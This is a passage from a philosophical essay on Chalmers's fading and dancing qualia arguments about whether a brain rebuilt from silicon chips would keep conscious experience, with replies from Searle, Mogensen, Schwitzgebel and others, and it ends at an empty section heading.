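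Searle could stipulate that nobody else is there, but imagining the case from the patient's point of view, as he recommends, doesn't help establish this, because the patient can't tell whether the voice he hears belongs to another conscious subject. Dennett adds that, on Searle's account, neuroscience couldn't tell either. The doctors could also never distinguish a patient who is going blind from one whose mental life continues unchanged, because only the patient would know and he couldn't tell them. But Dennett's suggestion doesn't explain where the patient's horror comes from, because even if a second subject is speaking, the original patient's new thoughts still need some basis in the brain.

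### Unsayable and unnoticed loss

Searle's patient has noticed a loss that he can't report. He correctly judges that he is blind but hears himself say that he can see, which leaves him trapped and terrified. Someone could also lose an experience without noticing. His words would then match his judgement, but the judgement would be wrong, and he would be as content as before.

The doctors can't tell from the patient's words whether he is in either condition. Suppose one doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that his experience survived, a 20% chance that he lost it and can't say so, and a 30% chance that he lost it without noticing. He is certain to say that he sees a red object in all three cases, so hearing him say it doesn't change the probabilities. Agreeing on a signal beforehand wouldn't help. If he promised to raise a finger if he found himself blind, the finger would stay down and he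 would look equally calm in all three cases.

Searle thinks we have evidence about other minds besides behaviour. He is convinced that his dog is conscious partly because he can see that its eyes, ears and skin work much like his own, and similar causes tend to have similar effects. But he admits that such similarity is sufficient but not necessary for ascribing a mind. So finding chips where there used to be neurons doesn't by itself show that the patient has lost conscious experience, and it certainly doesn't show whether he has noticed any loss.

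Chalmers's argument about new beliefs can rule out an unsayable loss, which the patient's report can't do. The argument requires that the chips are exact and that beliefs depend on what the brain's parts do, and the doctor can use it before the patient speaks. How she should then reassign the 20% depends on why she took the possibility of loss seriously. If she has independent reasons to think that silicon can't support experience, she should move it to unnoticed loss. If she had assumed that anyone who lost his experience would know, she should become more confident that the patient's experience survived. Chalmers wants her to conclude that it survived, and he argues against unnoticed loss by describing a half-silicon spectator who reports vivid colours.

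## Chalmers's half-silicon spectator, who reports vivid colours

Chalmers's spectator, Joe, is at a basketball game. Chips have replaced about half of his neurons, and he is exclaiming about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms. Chalmers introduced him in 1995 and used him again in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) to argue that a silicon brain with the right organisation would have experiences. Philosophers call this the fading qualia argument.

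The argument starts by assuming that an all-silicon functional isomorph of Chalmers, which he names Robot, has no experience at all, which is the opposite of what the argument concludes. Chalmers and Robot are both at the game. Chalmers sees the uniforms, hears the fans shouting, smells the junk food and has a throbbing headache. Robot responds to the same light and sound with the same remarks but feels nothing.

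Chalmers imagines a long row of people between himself and Robot, each with one more chip than the person before. The person with a single chip presumably has experiences much like Chalmers's, and the person with a single remaining neuron presumably has little or no experience. Somewhere along the row, then, experience either vanishes all at once, when the surgeon replaces one particular neuron, or fades. Chalmers argues that both are very unlikely, so the assumption that led to them is probably false and Robot is conscious.

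### If one neuron made the difference

Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a person could have vivid experiences until the surgeon replaces one more neuron, and then have none. The surgeon could switch the person's whole field of experience off and on by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Any particular point for the loss, such as when half the neurons are gone, would be arbitrary. The surgeon could also replace the neuron piece by piece, so that a few molecules would separate a rich conscious life from nothing. His main objection is that a sudden loss would require "brute discontinuities in the laws of nature", unlike any we know of. He says that in all the fundamental laws found so far, when one quantity depends on another, it changes continuously with it.

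In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel also finds a sudden loss of experience implausible. He adds that experience seems to depend on large groups of neurons, and that a change to one neuron rarely matters much unless its effects spread. The effects of replacing a neuron with a chip couldn't spread, because the chip sends the same signals as the neuron did.

The point about experience going off and on is the weakest of these. Mogensen cites a hypothesis, which has some experimental support, that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. We wouldn't notice the gaps because we wouldn't be conscious during them. But Chalmers's objection about the laws of nature doesn't depend on whether anyone would notice.

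### If experience faded

If experience fades along the row, Joe is somewhere in the middle and has much less experience than Chalmers, but still some. Chalmers supposes that Joe sees pale pink where Chalmers sees bright red. Many shades that look different to Chalmers look the same to Joe. Joe hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as only a slight twinge.

A gradual loss has to include a stage like this. If the colours stayed bright and all the differences between shades remained until everything vanished at once, the loss would again be sudden.

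Joe is a functional isomorph of Chalmers, so he describes the uniforms as bright red and complains about the noise. On the functional account of judgement, he believes what he says. He can sort the uniforms by shade as accurately as ever and thinks he sees the differences, but many of them are missing from his experience. He is wrong about almost everything he experiences, and paying closer attention would not correct him.

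Chalmers accepts that Robot might be this badly wrong if it had no experience, because "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong". But Joe is conscious and thinks as clearly as Chalmers does, so Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that Joe could be so mistaken about his own experience. That would mean that thought and conscious experience can be mismatched to a degree we have no reason to expect.

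Experience does fade in ordinary life, for instance when someone falls asleep, but Chalmers points out that what the brain does changes too. A drowsy person doesn't usually insist that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. Similarly, a dog experiences colour less richly than a person does and is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe's experience, by contrast, would have to fade while everything his brain did stayed the same.

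Speaks's student handout *Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (2018) condenses the argument into two premises. The first is that if absent qualia are naturally possible, then fading qualia are too. The second is that fading qualia are not naturally possible. It follows that absent qualia are not naturally possible. The case against a sudden loss supports the first premise, and the case against Joe's massive error supports the second.

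Chalmers objects to what the people in the middle of the long row would be like. He denies that he is reasoning as in the ancient puzzle of the heap, where taking one grain of sand from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so that even a single grain is apparently a heap. He doesn't assume that one more chip can never make the difference between some experience and none, and he allows for the sake of argument that a very faint experience might disappear at some step.

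### How far the conclusion reaches

If the argument works for silicon, it also works for much stranger materials. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons one by one with tiny people who follow the same rules. The tiny people then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one of them does all the work. As long as the pattern of cause and effect survives, Chalmers concludes, the whole system has experiences, though the worker inside it doesn't share them. His conclusion also applies to a brain made of the population of China and to something close to Searle's Chinese room. Anyone certain that such systems feel nothing will think the argument contains a mistake.

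Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved his conclusion. He compares the argument to Schrödinger's cat, which showed what supporters of each interpretation of quantum mechanics would have to accept, without settling which interpretation was right. Anyone who thinks Robot lacks experience has to say what happens to the people in the row, and he thinks every answer has consequences that are hard to accept.

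The argument also shows at most that Robot has some experience. Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red, and the people in between might see intermediate colours. They wouldn't be wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were, so they wouldn't be making Joe's kind of error. Organisational invariance is the stronger claim that isomorphs have exactly the same experiences. Chalmers supports it with another argument, in which someone switches between a piece of brain and its silicon copy.

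### How Chalmers uses the report

Chalmers works out in advance that Joe, the half-silicon spectator, will say "bright red". If silicon could not support experience, Joe would experience only faint pink, and Chalmers objects to this mismatch. He doesn't treat Joe's words as testimony, which would have a likelihood ratio of 1 because Joe would say the same thing whether or not silicon could support experience.

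The argument can still affect what the doctor believes before any operation. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that full replacement removes experience. Chalmers asks her how this would happen. She gives only a 2% chance to a sudden loss at one neuron, and an 8% chance to a gradual loss that leaves clear-headed people massively mistaken about their own experience. If those are the only ways to lose experience, the total chance can't be more than 10%, so her estimates are inconsistent.

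Chalmers wants her to lower the 50% to 10%. But she could also restore consistency by raising her estimate of how likely Joe's error is. Which estimate she should change depends on how good her reasons are for each, and therefore on why anyone should think Joe's error is improbable.

### Evidence from unaltered brains

Chalmers relies on the premise that conscious beings can generally judge their own experience accurately, as long as they aren't distracted or irrational. He presents this as a lesson from known cases. Some people with brain damage deny that they are blind, but he excludes them because their reasoning is impaired. Block disputes how he distinguishes these cases from others.

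Some philosophers, including Schwitzgebel, think that even healthy people are often wrong about their current experience. Even if healthy people are usually right, all the evidence for this comes from brains made of living cells, including the drowsy person's and the dog's. It doesn't show whether introspection would stay accurate if the material changed.

A car's fuel gauge, for example, measures the height of a float in the tank. It may have always been accurate with fuel, but it will still read full if someone fills the tank with water. The gauge hasn't broken, and its record with fuel gave no reason to expect it to be accurate with water. We know that water won't run an engine, whereas we don't know whether silicon supports experience, so the analogy shows only that a record of accuracy in one material may not carry over to another.

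Chalmers could reply that people always generalise from cases they have observed to cases they haven't. When chemists make a new material, for example, nobody doubts that gravity will act on it. This is a fair point, but people have seen gravity act on many different materials, whereas they have checked introspection only in brains made of one kind of material. The dispute is about whether that material matters.

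Joe's error would also have a simple explanation, since his chips send the signals that normally accompany bright red. Schwitzgebel argues that someone who takes the biological view seriously should therefore expect the error, and that someone who already doubts Robot's word has little reason to trust Joe's.

The premise still has some force. It is simpler to suppose that Chalmers, Joe and Robot are all conscious and all describe their experiences correctly. Schwitzgebel agrees that this would be more elegant, but the opponent suspects that the truth is less tidy. Joe's predicted error shouldn't make the doctor abandon strong biological reasons for thinking silent loss highly probable, but if she had no particular reasons for thinking so, she should probably move somewhat towards Chalmers's view.

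### No definite experience to get wrong

Mogensen's reply (*Synthese*, October 2025) doesn't require Joe to be wrong about his experience. He accepts the premise about introspection for the sake of argument but denies that Joe is a counterexample to it.

Mogensen begins with a version of the biological view on which an experience simply is a certain kind of brain activity, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. He calls the person at the unaltered end of the row Dave. On this view, Dave's experience of the game is one large pattern of activity that connects many parts of his brain.

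As chips replace Dave's neurons, the pattern of activity stays the same, because each chip does what the neuron did. No different pattern appears that could be an experience of pale pink. Only the pattern's status as brain activity becomes less clear. Nobody has an exact rule for how many of a brain's cells could be silicon before it stopped being a brain, so in the intermediate cases there may be no fact about whether the pattern is brain activity.

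Mogensen compares Joe's case to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether the pedestal still holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of Plato or a fainter bronze of Aristotle. In the same way, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience. So it is indeterminate whether he is experiencing anything at all.

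Suppose one could reasonably draw the line for being a brain anywhere between 40% and 60% living tissue, and no place in this range is more correct than another. On supervaluationism, one standard theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true wherever one draws the line in this range, false if it is false wherever one draws it, and otherwise neither.

| Living tissue | Share of the permitted lines on which the person has Dave's vivid experience | Does the person have it? |
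|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | Yes |
| 55% | 75% | Indeterminate |
| 45% | 25% | Indeterminate |
| 30% | 0% | No |

The share in the middle column can serve as a degree of truth. It falls slightly with each replacement, so something changes gradually along the row, though the colours never become paler.

Suppose Joe has 50% living tissue and says he is having a vivid experience of red. If the line for consciousness is at 45%, he is having that experience and his report is correct. If it is at 55%, he has no experience and is in the same position as Robot. No permitted line makes Joe conscious but wrong about what his experience is like, so he doesn't violate Chalmers's premise.

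Joe may also insist that he is definitely conscious, and he would be wrong. Mogensen doesn't think this matters. Chalmers bases his premise on observed cases, and there are no uncontroversial observed cases of people who are neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, so we have no record of such people being right about their condition.

The reply also avoids a sudden loss, at least in one sense. For any particular neuron, it isn't true that experience ended when the surgeon replaced it, because that holds on only one way of drawing the line. It is still true that experience ended at some neuron or other, since this holds wherever one draws the line. Mogensen admits that this may bother some readers, and he offers them a further defence that doesn't depend on rejecting sudden loss.

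### Whether experience can be indeterminate

Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, think there can't be borderline cases of experience. They say that however faint or confused an experience is, either there is something it is like to have it or there isn't. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that experience can be neither definitely present nor definitely absent.

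Schwitzgebel also thinks pale pink is a misleading picture of fading consciousness, because seeing pink is different from seeing red but isn't obviously less of an experience. He thinks it may be impossible to imagine a borderline case of consciousness, so our failure to imagine one isn't good evidence that such cases don't exist.

Mogensen argues that evolution makes borderline cases of consciousness likely. Humans descend from single-celled organisms through a long series of small changes. If there are no borderline cases, then either some tiny change produced the first conscious creature from parents with no experience, or something more extreme is true, such as that even the simplest organisms are conscious. He adds that insisting on a sharp boundary for experience comes close to begging the question. Brain activity clearly has a vague boundary, so anyone who thinks experience is brain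 activity should expect experience to have one too.

Chalmers's best reply is probably to ask what law of nature applies to Joe. He holds that experience is distinct from brain activity and that laws of nature connect the two. The word "brain" is vague because nobody has needed to decide how much silicon a brain can contain. It would be strange if a basic law were vague for the same reason. A law would more naturally involve an exact quantity, such as the proportion of living tissue, and Chalmers could then ask whether experience changes smoothly with that quantity or jumps.

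Mogensen can avoid this question because the view he considers holds that experience is identical to brain activity, which leaves no extra law to find. Once we have described the mixture of cells and chips in Joe's head, we only have to decide whether to call it a brain. So his reply works well for people who hold this view, but less well for those who think that experience is distinct from brain activity and that a law of nature ties it to living tissue.

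Mogensen's reply adds another way that replacement could remove experience. The doctor had given 2% to a sudden loss and 8% to a fade. If she now gives 15% to a loss that passes through indeterminate cases, she can consistently put the total chance of loss as high as 25%.

### Replacing only the visual neurons

So far it hasn't mattered which neurons the surgeon replaces first. Suppose she begins with all the neurons that carry visual information and leaves the others alone. If each kind of experience depended on its own patch of living tissue, Joe would still hear the crowd and feel his headache, but he would definitely see nothing, even while saying that the uniforms were bright red. He would be a conscious and rational person who was badly wrong about his own experience, and Chalmers's argument would work again.

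To avoid this, Mogensen relies on what he calls neural holism, the view that the brain activity behind sounds or pains is conscious only as part of a pattern across the whole brain. Joe's chips still contribute visual information to that pattern, so he can't lose only his sight. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts as brain activity, it is also indeterminate whether he hears the crowd.

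Mogensen supports this with a more general view called phenomenal holism. On this view, everything a person experiences at one moment forms a single whole, and each part is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. This would explain why a spectator has a single experience that includes the colours, the noise and the headache. It also fits the global neuronal workspace theory, which links consciousness to widespread sharing of information across the brain. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats, and defended it with the philosopher Tim Bayne.

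Holism is still controversial, and in a 2024 version of his paper, Mogensen calls his reliance on it the greatest weakness of his reply. It is hard to deny that experience has vague boundaries without begging the question against the biological view, but someone who accepts that view can still reject holism. Block, for example, thinks consciousness is biological and is sympathetic to the idea that visual experience can arise from activity in the back of the brain alone.

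Mogensen answers that this idea is also a problem for Chalmers. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that local activity in visual areas can be enough for visual experience. Such activity might never reach the parts of the brain that produce judgements and reports. A healthy person could then have experiences that they didn't notice through introspection, and Chalmers's premise would be doubtful even for ordinary people. So Chalmers can't use the fading qualia argument against the biological view, whether he accepts holism or rejects it for Lamme's reasons.

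He could still reject holism for another reason. Mogensen mentions the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, who argues against holism without relying on a local theory like Lamme's. But Mogensen thinks his own weaker version of holism avoids Lee's objections.

Chalmers could also kehis holism and make a different argument. Suppose that visual neurons make up a fifth of Joe's brain, and that a brain with a fifth of its cells replaced is still definitely a brain. On Mogensen's account, Joe then sees the uniforms as vividly as Dave does, even though chips do all of his visual processing. If silicon can play this role in seeing red when the rest of the brain is alive, it is less clear why it couldn't do so when the rest is silicon too. Mogensen can reply that only the status of the whole matters, just as a bronze statue with a gold hand is still a bronze. This reply is consistent, but it may not appeal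 to someone who held the biological view because silicon seemed unable to produce any experience of red.

### Fainter handwriting

According to epistemicism, questions have answers even when a term is vague, so there is an exact number of chips at which Joe's brain stops being a brain, though we can't know what it is. On this view, if experience is brain activity, a vivid experience disappears when the surgeon replaces one particular neuron. Chalmers would call this absurd, but Mogensen tries to show that it isn't.

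He imagines writing a sentence about a friend's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter down the page until it disappears, but every sentence, however faint, still describes the socks as bright yellow.

Mogensen suggests that experience could work in the same way. An experience of the game represents the uniforms as bright red, as a sentence could. Philosophers call what an experience represents its content, and what does the representing its vehicle. As chips replace neurons, the vehicle could gradually deteriorate while the content stays the same, until one more replacement leaves no vehicle and therefore no content.

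This would also explain why Joe doesn't notice anything. When someone tries to attend to her experience of a blue sky, she mostly attends to the blue of the sky. It is difficult, perhaps impossible, to notice anything about an experience apart from what it represents. Joe's experience represents the same bright red as Dave's, so it isn't surprising that he can't detect that its vehicle is in worse condition.

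Nick Bostrom made a related suggestion in 2006, that Joe's experience has the same quality as Dave's but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person is hurting than when two are. Mogensen objects that this doesn't explain what happens at the end of the row. If reducing the quantity never changes the quality, Robot is conscious as well. If the quality stays the same until all experience vanishes at the last step, the disappearance is sudden, a possibility Bostrom doesn't defend.

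Chalmers could question whether an experience can deteriorate as handwriting does. A reader can see that the writing is getting fainter, even though the socks it mentions are not. If the deterioration of Joe's experience changes what it is like for him, then he is missing something about his own experience. If it doesn't, then what it is like for him stays the same until his experience suddenly ends. The handwriting example shows that content can be lost abruptly while whatever carries it deteriorates gradually. But we understand why a fading sentence becomes unreadable when it does, because we know what marks a reader needs. Nobody has a similar account of how much living tissue an experience needs.

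### An equation for a sudden collapse

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend sudden loss of experience with an example from mathematics. They argue that philosophers too readily assume that an abrupt change in one thing requires an abrupt change in whatever it depends on. Many systems spend most of their time in a stable state, and a tiny change in conditions can remove that state, so that the system moves to a different one.

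Mogensen describes their example. Let H stand for how vivid a person's experience is, and let L correspond to the number of active neurons in the brain, on a scale that includes negative values. Vividness changes over time according to this equation:

rate of change of H = LH + H³ − H⁵

Vividness stays constant when the right-hand side is zero. This is always so when H is 0, and otherwise it requires H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) ÷ 2. Some of these levels are unstable, which means that the slightest disturbance would move vividness away from them. The stable ones, in arbitrary units, are:

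| L | Stable levels of vividness |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 or 0 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 or 0 |
| −0.26 | 0 |

As chips replace neurons, L falls and vividness slowly declines with it. When L reaches −0.25, vividness is about 0.71. If L falls any further, the only stable level of vividness is zero, and the experience collapses. Replacing a single neuron could take L past this point.

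Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness follows an equation like this. They say only that we shouldn't assume otherwise. He also points out that vividness in their example passes through every value between 0.71 and zero, and the equation doesn't specify whether this takes a millisecond or a month. Only the stability of a level changes abruptly, and whether the person is having an experience can't depend on that, since any level above zero means that they are.

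The mathematics supports his point about speed. Just past the threshold, vividness hardly changes at first, and this delay becomes about ten times longer if the step past the threshold is a hundred times smaller. Replacing one neuron among tens of billions is a very small step, so the collapse could be slow compared with other changes that the equation describes.

Chalmers's best reply is already in a footnote to his 1995 paper. He accepts that small changes can have large effects in some systems, but says that the large effect still passes through intermediate values, so the qualia still fade. While Joe's vividness falls from 0.71 to zero, he goes on talking about bright red uniforms. In the equation, his vividness also fades gradually before the collapse. If it started at 1.41, it has already halved by the time it reaches the threshold, and he hasn't noticed.

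Sebastián and Martínez could answer that a brief error during a collapse is easier to accept than a lasting one. That would help if the collapse were quick and followed little fading, but they would need evidence for both. Sudden changes in ordinary brains, such as the onset of a seizure, aren't enough evidence, because they result from the effects that neurons have on one another, and the chips reproduce all of those effects. Their equation would have to describe how vividness depends on living neurons even when every signal in the brain stays the same.

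Suppose vividness has collapsed to zero and the surgeon puts back the last few neurons removed, so that L returns to −0.20. Vividness stays at zero, because zero is stable there too, and it won't recover unless L rises above zero. Under this equation, then, swapping one neuron back and forth wouldn't turn experience off and on, as Chalmers feared it would. But Chalmers could object that two people could then have the same mixture of neurons and chips, and the same signals in their brains, while one had vivid experiences and the other had none, only because the surgeon had once replaced a few more of the second person's neurons.

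## A switch between a neural circuit and its silicon copy

The fading qualia argument leaves open the possibility that a silicon brain would see blue where the brain it copies sees red. Chalmers designed the dancing qualia argument to rule this out as well.

Chalmers first assumes, in order to refute it, that he sees red when he looks at an apple and his all-silicon isomorph sees blue. Somewhere in the row of people with partly replaced brains between them, two must have brains that differ by no more than a tenth but see noticeably different colours. For simplicity, he takes himself to be one of the two and calls the other Bill. Bill has chips in one small region where Chalmers has neurons, and sees the apple as blue.

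A surgeon now copies Bill's silicon circuit and puts the copy in Chalmers's head as a backup. Both circuits receive signals from the rest of the brain, so they stay in step, but a switch allows only one of them at a time to send signals back. While the neural circuit is sending signals, Chalmers sees red and the silicon circuit has no effect. When the surgeon flips the switch, Chalmers has the same working parts as Bill, so he should see blue. If she keeps flipping it, the colour he sees when he looks at the apple "dances" between red and blue.

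Chalmers doesn't react when the switch is flipped, because the silicon circuit sends the rest of his brain the same signals that the neural circuit would have sent. He doesn't flinch, exclaim or lose his train of thought. On the functional account of judgement, he doesn't judge that anything has changed either. Chalmers thinks that even people who reject this account should doubt that swapping one circuit for its equivalent could add a thought like "My qualia just flipped".

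Chalmers finds this outcome extremely implausible. In the scenario, he is rational and paying full attention to the apple, yet he can't notice that the colour he experiences has changed completely. Chalmers holds that a rational, attentive person can notice a significant change in their own experience. He concludes that the switch makes no such change and that Bill sees red too. He compares the alternative to the idea that the world came into existence five minutes ago, which is coherent but not worth taking seriously. He adds that anyone who gives up his principle loses their reason for thinking that the colours they experience are steady, since the material of ordinary brains changes too.

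### Why only a tenth of the brain

The swap has to be small enough that the same person exists before and after. If the switch replaced half of Chalmers's brain, one could reasonably say that flipping it created someone new, who had never seen the apple as red and so had no change to notice. Chalmers thinks 10% is small enough to avoid this problem, and that 20% or 25% might be as well.

But smaller swaps may also produce smaller changes in experience. Suppose red and blue are 50 steps apart, where a step is the smallest difference in colour a person can notice. If the surgeon replaces the brain in ten stages, at least one stage must shift the colour by five steps or more, because ten smaller shifts couldn't add up to 50. In general, if the colours are D steps apart and there are n stages, some stage shifts the colour by at least D ÷ n steps. The argument works only if D ÷ n is at least 1.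 With ten stages, it could therefore miss a total change of fewer than ten steps, such as from dark red to a slightly darker red. With 20 stages, it could miss a change of fewer than 20 steps.

Chalmers doesn't think these mild changes are a serious problem for his argument. He thinks it would be odd if the laws of nature allowed silicon to shift colours slightly but no further. He also points out that colour experience may depend mostly on a small area of the visual cortex. If so, a single small swap would produce the whole change, and the argument would cover even the mildest noticeable difference.

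The arithmetic doesn't determine which stage produces a noticeable change. If the change comes between 40% and 50% silicon, the person at the switch already has a brain that is 40% silicon. This matters because the evidence about introspection comes only from living brains. Chalmers avoids the problem by supposing that he is one of the pair, but he can suppose this only if the first small swap makes a noticeable difference.

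He admits some other gaps. The surgeon can't swap circuits between brains that run at very different speeds, so the argument doesn't rule out that speed affects colour. It also doesn't rule out an effect of the distant past, such as someone seeing green instead of red because he was born in the Southern Hemisphere. And a person might not notice a change at the edge of vision because he wasn't attending to it. Chalmers considers all these possibilities arbitrary. The last, for example, would presumably require the colour to change back whenever the person attended to it.

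### A result known in advance

Chalmers thinks this experiment is not worth performing because he would be sure to report a constant red, although he expects the evidence to be hard to dispute.

His report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't add evidence, and another rule of probability leads to the same conclusion. Before an experiment with two possible results, a person's confidence in a hypothesis should equal the average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how likely that result is:

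confidence now = (probability of "constant red" × confidence after it) + (probability of "it changed" × confidence after it)

If "constant red" is certain, the second part is zero, so his confidence should be the same after the report as it is now. Someone who expects a guaranteed result to make him more confident should already be that confident.

He might mean that the experiment would test whether the two circuits are equivalent. Suppose a doctor is 99% sure that they are. If they aren't, she expects the subject to cry out if his colours dance and to stay calm if his colours are constant. A calm report is then certain if his colours are constant and 99% likely if they dance. If she was 50% confident that his colours are constant, a calm report should raise her confidence to about 50.3%. This is weak evidence, and it would be easy to dispute.

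He might instead mean that he would have private evidence, because he would see the apple stay red. On containment views of introspection, his judgement about how the apple looks now can include the look itself. But his judgement that the colour has stayed the same also concerns how the apple looked before the flip, which he can only remember. So containment views help him less than they help a patient who asks only about his current experience.

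Chalmers may instead be predicting how people would react. Most people would find it hard to argue with a man who calmly said that nothing had happened, and harder still if they had been through the switch themselves. He is probably right about that, but whether people find the man's report persuasive doesn't show whether his experience changed.

A more charitable interpretation is that thinking through the experiment should change people's minds. Someone who believes that silicon might turn red into blue may never have realised that the subject's experience could then switch between the two colours without the subject noticing. Realising this may reasonably make her less confident that silicon could have this effect. No one needs to have an operation for her to change her mind, which makes sense of the remark that the experiment would be pointless. But her change of mind doesn't make the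 subject's report stronger evidence.

In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides doubts that the result is guaranteed. If brains are partly random, two circuits that start in the same state may soon drift apart. Each circuit's signals might seem normal, but a brain that kept switching between them could receive a sequence that neither would have produced alone. Aides compares this to a program with a random element that makes two slightly different videos. Each looks fine, but a viewer might easily notice something wrong if someone alternated their frames.

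The surgeon could prevent a jolt by matching the circuits' states whenever she flipped the switch. If she didn't, the subject might well notice one, but he could notice the same jolt if both circuits were made of living neurons. His surprise would then show that the circuits' states had diverged, not that silicon had changed how the apple's colour looked to him.

### A change of experience and an experience of change

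Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) say in *Let's Dance!* that the argument confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. Their subject, Bob, has a switch between his own visual cortex and a silicon copy. They call him CarboBob when the living cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one, so flipping the switch changes which experience occurs, but it doesn't follow that anyone experiences a change. Similarly, if someone who sees red leaves a room and someone who sees blue walks in, neither sees a colour change.

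They think Chalmers's wording hides this step. The visual cortex is part of what does the seeing, so there is no spectator in the rest of the brain who watches pictures from one cortex and then the other. Such a spectator is easy to imagine when Chalmers writes that the colours change "before my eyes". They don't insist that CarboBob and SiliBob are two people, because they think counting people either by their material or by their organisation would beg the question. They ask instead whether the newly connected system experiences any change, and give three arguments that it doesn't.

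The first concerns recollection. To notice that the apple has changed colour, SiliBob has to recall how it looked before. If experiences are distinct from physical states, as Chalmers holds, the brain can't store an old experience and retrieve it for comparison. Van Heuveln and colleagues propose that the brain rebuilds the experience, using some of the mechanisms that were active the first time, which in Bob's case are in the visual cortex. SiliBob remembers looking at an apple a moment ago, but his silicon cortex rebuilds the memory in blue, so he compares a blue apple with a remembered blue apple and finds no difference.

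In their second argument, they change the thought experiment so that each flip replaces the whole brain. A machine instantly copies the brain in the other material and destroys the original. SiliBob would then have exactly the same experiences even if CarboBob had never existed, so he has no access to CarboBob's red. They argue that the same is true of the original switch, because the disconnected cortex does not affect what the connected system experiences.

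Their third argument combines these ideas. If SiliBob experienced a change, some physical state of his would have to correspond to that experience. But his physical state is the same as it would be if the silicon cortex had been connected all along, and in that case he would experience no change. So he doesn't experience one after the flip either.

Chalmers has replied by accepting that his argument fails if CarboBob and SiliBob are different subjects, but he thinks that replacing a small part of the visual cortex is unlikely to turn one person into another. If a tenth of the brain seems too much, he is willing to use a twentieth. He also says that his argument requires only that the experiences before and after the flip belong to the same person. The subject doesn't have to notice the change, which would be impossible in this set-up.

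This is a good answer to the second and third arguments. Replacing the whole brain brings back the doubt about personal identity that Chalmers avoids by keeping the swap small, so a conclusion about that case may not carry over to his. The third argument correctly explains why SiliBob notices nothing. A driver notices a traffic light change from red to green because her brain still carries a trace of the red, while SiliBob's brain carries no such trace after the flip. But Chalmers already agrees that SiliBob notices nothing. He finds it incredible that a person's experience could change so much without their noticing.

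Bob's opinion about who he is doesn't help, because he will say he is the same person whether or not he is. Chalmers accepts this too. He thinks a person's sense of identity would survive the replacement of 75% of the brain even though the person might not, so he relies on the size of the swap rather than on what the subject says about himself.

The argument from recollection is harder for him to answer, because it explains how a rational, attentive person could miss the change. If the colours Bob remembers change along with the ones he sees, he can't detect the change by comparing them.

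Chalmers could respond with a version that doesn't depend on memory. Each half of the brain processes the opposite half of the visual field, so the surgeon could connect the switch to the colour-processing tissue on one side only. Suppose that colour experience depends on this tissue and that replacing it with silicon turns red into blue. When Bob looks at the middle of the apple, he should then see one half as red and the other as blue at the same time. He would still say that the apple was red all over. This is at least as hard to believe as the original case, and faulty memory can't explain it. An opponent would have to say that Bob compares the two halves using signals that match even though the colours he experiences differ.

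### Change blindness and the red tree

Schwitzgebel has challenged the premise that attentive people can notice large changes in their experience. In 2010 he appealed to change blindness, in which people fail to see large changes in what is in front of them. In one kind of case, a conversation is briefly interrupted, and a person doesn't realise that they are now talking to someone else.

Chalmers can say that people in these cases weren't attending to what changed. Schwitzgebel doubts that this is always true, since people do attend to someone they are talking to, though he admits it can be hard to say exactly what they are attending to. He also admits that these failures may be less severe than the one in Chalmers's case. And he grants that they are failures to notice a change in experience only if experience is fairly rich. If people experience only a few things at a time, a detail that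 changed unnoticed may never have been part of their experience.

Change blindness shows that people often don't notice large changes, which is compatible with Chalmers's principle that they can notice them. A person who has missed a change in a picture will usually see it once someone points it out, but no hint would help the subject notice a change in experience when the circuits are switched. Change blindness should therefore make us less confident that people monitor their experience closely, but it is not a precedent for a change that nobody could detect however hard they tried.

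Schwitzgebel's later objection, in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, relies on an analogy and doesn't need a precedent. He imagines looking at a green tree 50 feet away in good light, when his vision is reliable. If the tree were red but a device between him and the tree converted its red light into green, we would expect him to judge wrongly that the tree is green. His good eyesight would be no reason to think he was right. In the same way, the silicon circuit sends the rest of the brain the signals that normally go with red, so we should expect introspection to go wrong if the experience is actually blue.

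One might object that people don't observe their own experiences from a distance, as they observe trees. Schwitzgebel considers a different model, on which a person experiences whatever the brain's introspective system represents. If that system represents red, the person sees red. To make the experienced colours switch back and forth, the surgeon would then have to put the switch on the introspective system itself. The silicon version would function like the living one but produce a different experience, and the subject would have no concept or memory that could register the difference.

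He thinks something similar happens in ordinary life. A person sees one shade of maroon, blinks, and sees a slightly different one without noticing, because colour memory isn't that precise. He grants that the difference between the maroons is far smaller than the one at Chalmers's switch. But in both cases, he says, the person has no concept or memory suited to tracking the change.

This comparison is weaker than the one with the tree. People can often tell two similar maroons apart when they see them side by side, but the person with half a red apple and half a blue one could not tell the halves apart. The tree comparison covers that case too, because the signals from both halves are the ones that normally go with red. It shows only that someone who already had reason to think silicon changes colours shouldn't give up that view because the subject fails to notice.

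Schwitzgebel also mentions, but sets aside, the technical worry that a brain with a backup circuit and a switch isn't strictly isomorphic to an ordinary brain, because it has extra parts. If experience depends on the whole system, installing the backup might itself change what the person sees. Chalmers would say that a circuit with no effect on the rest of the brain is not part of the relevant organisation.

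### How Chalmers ranked his two arguments

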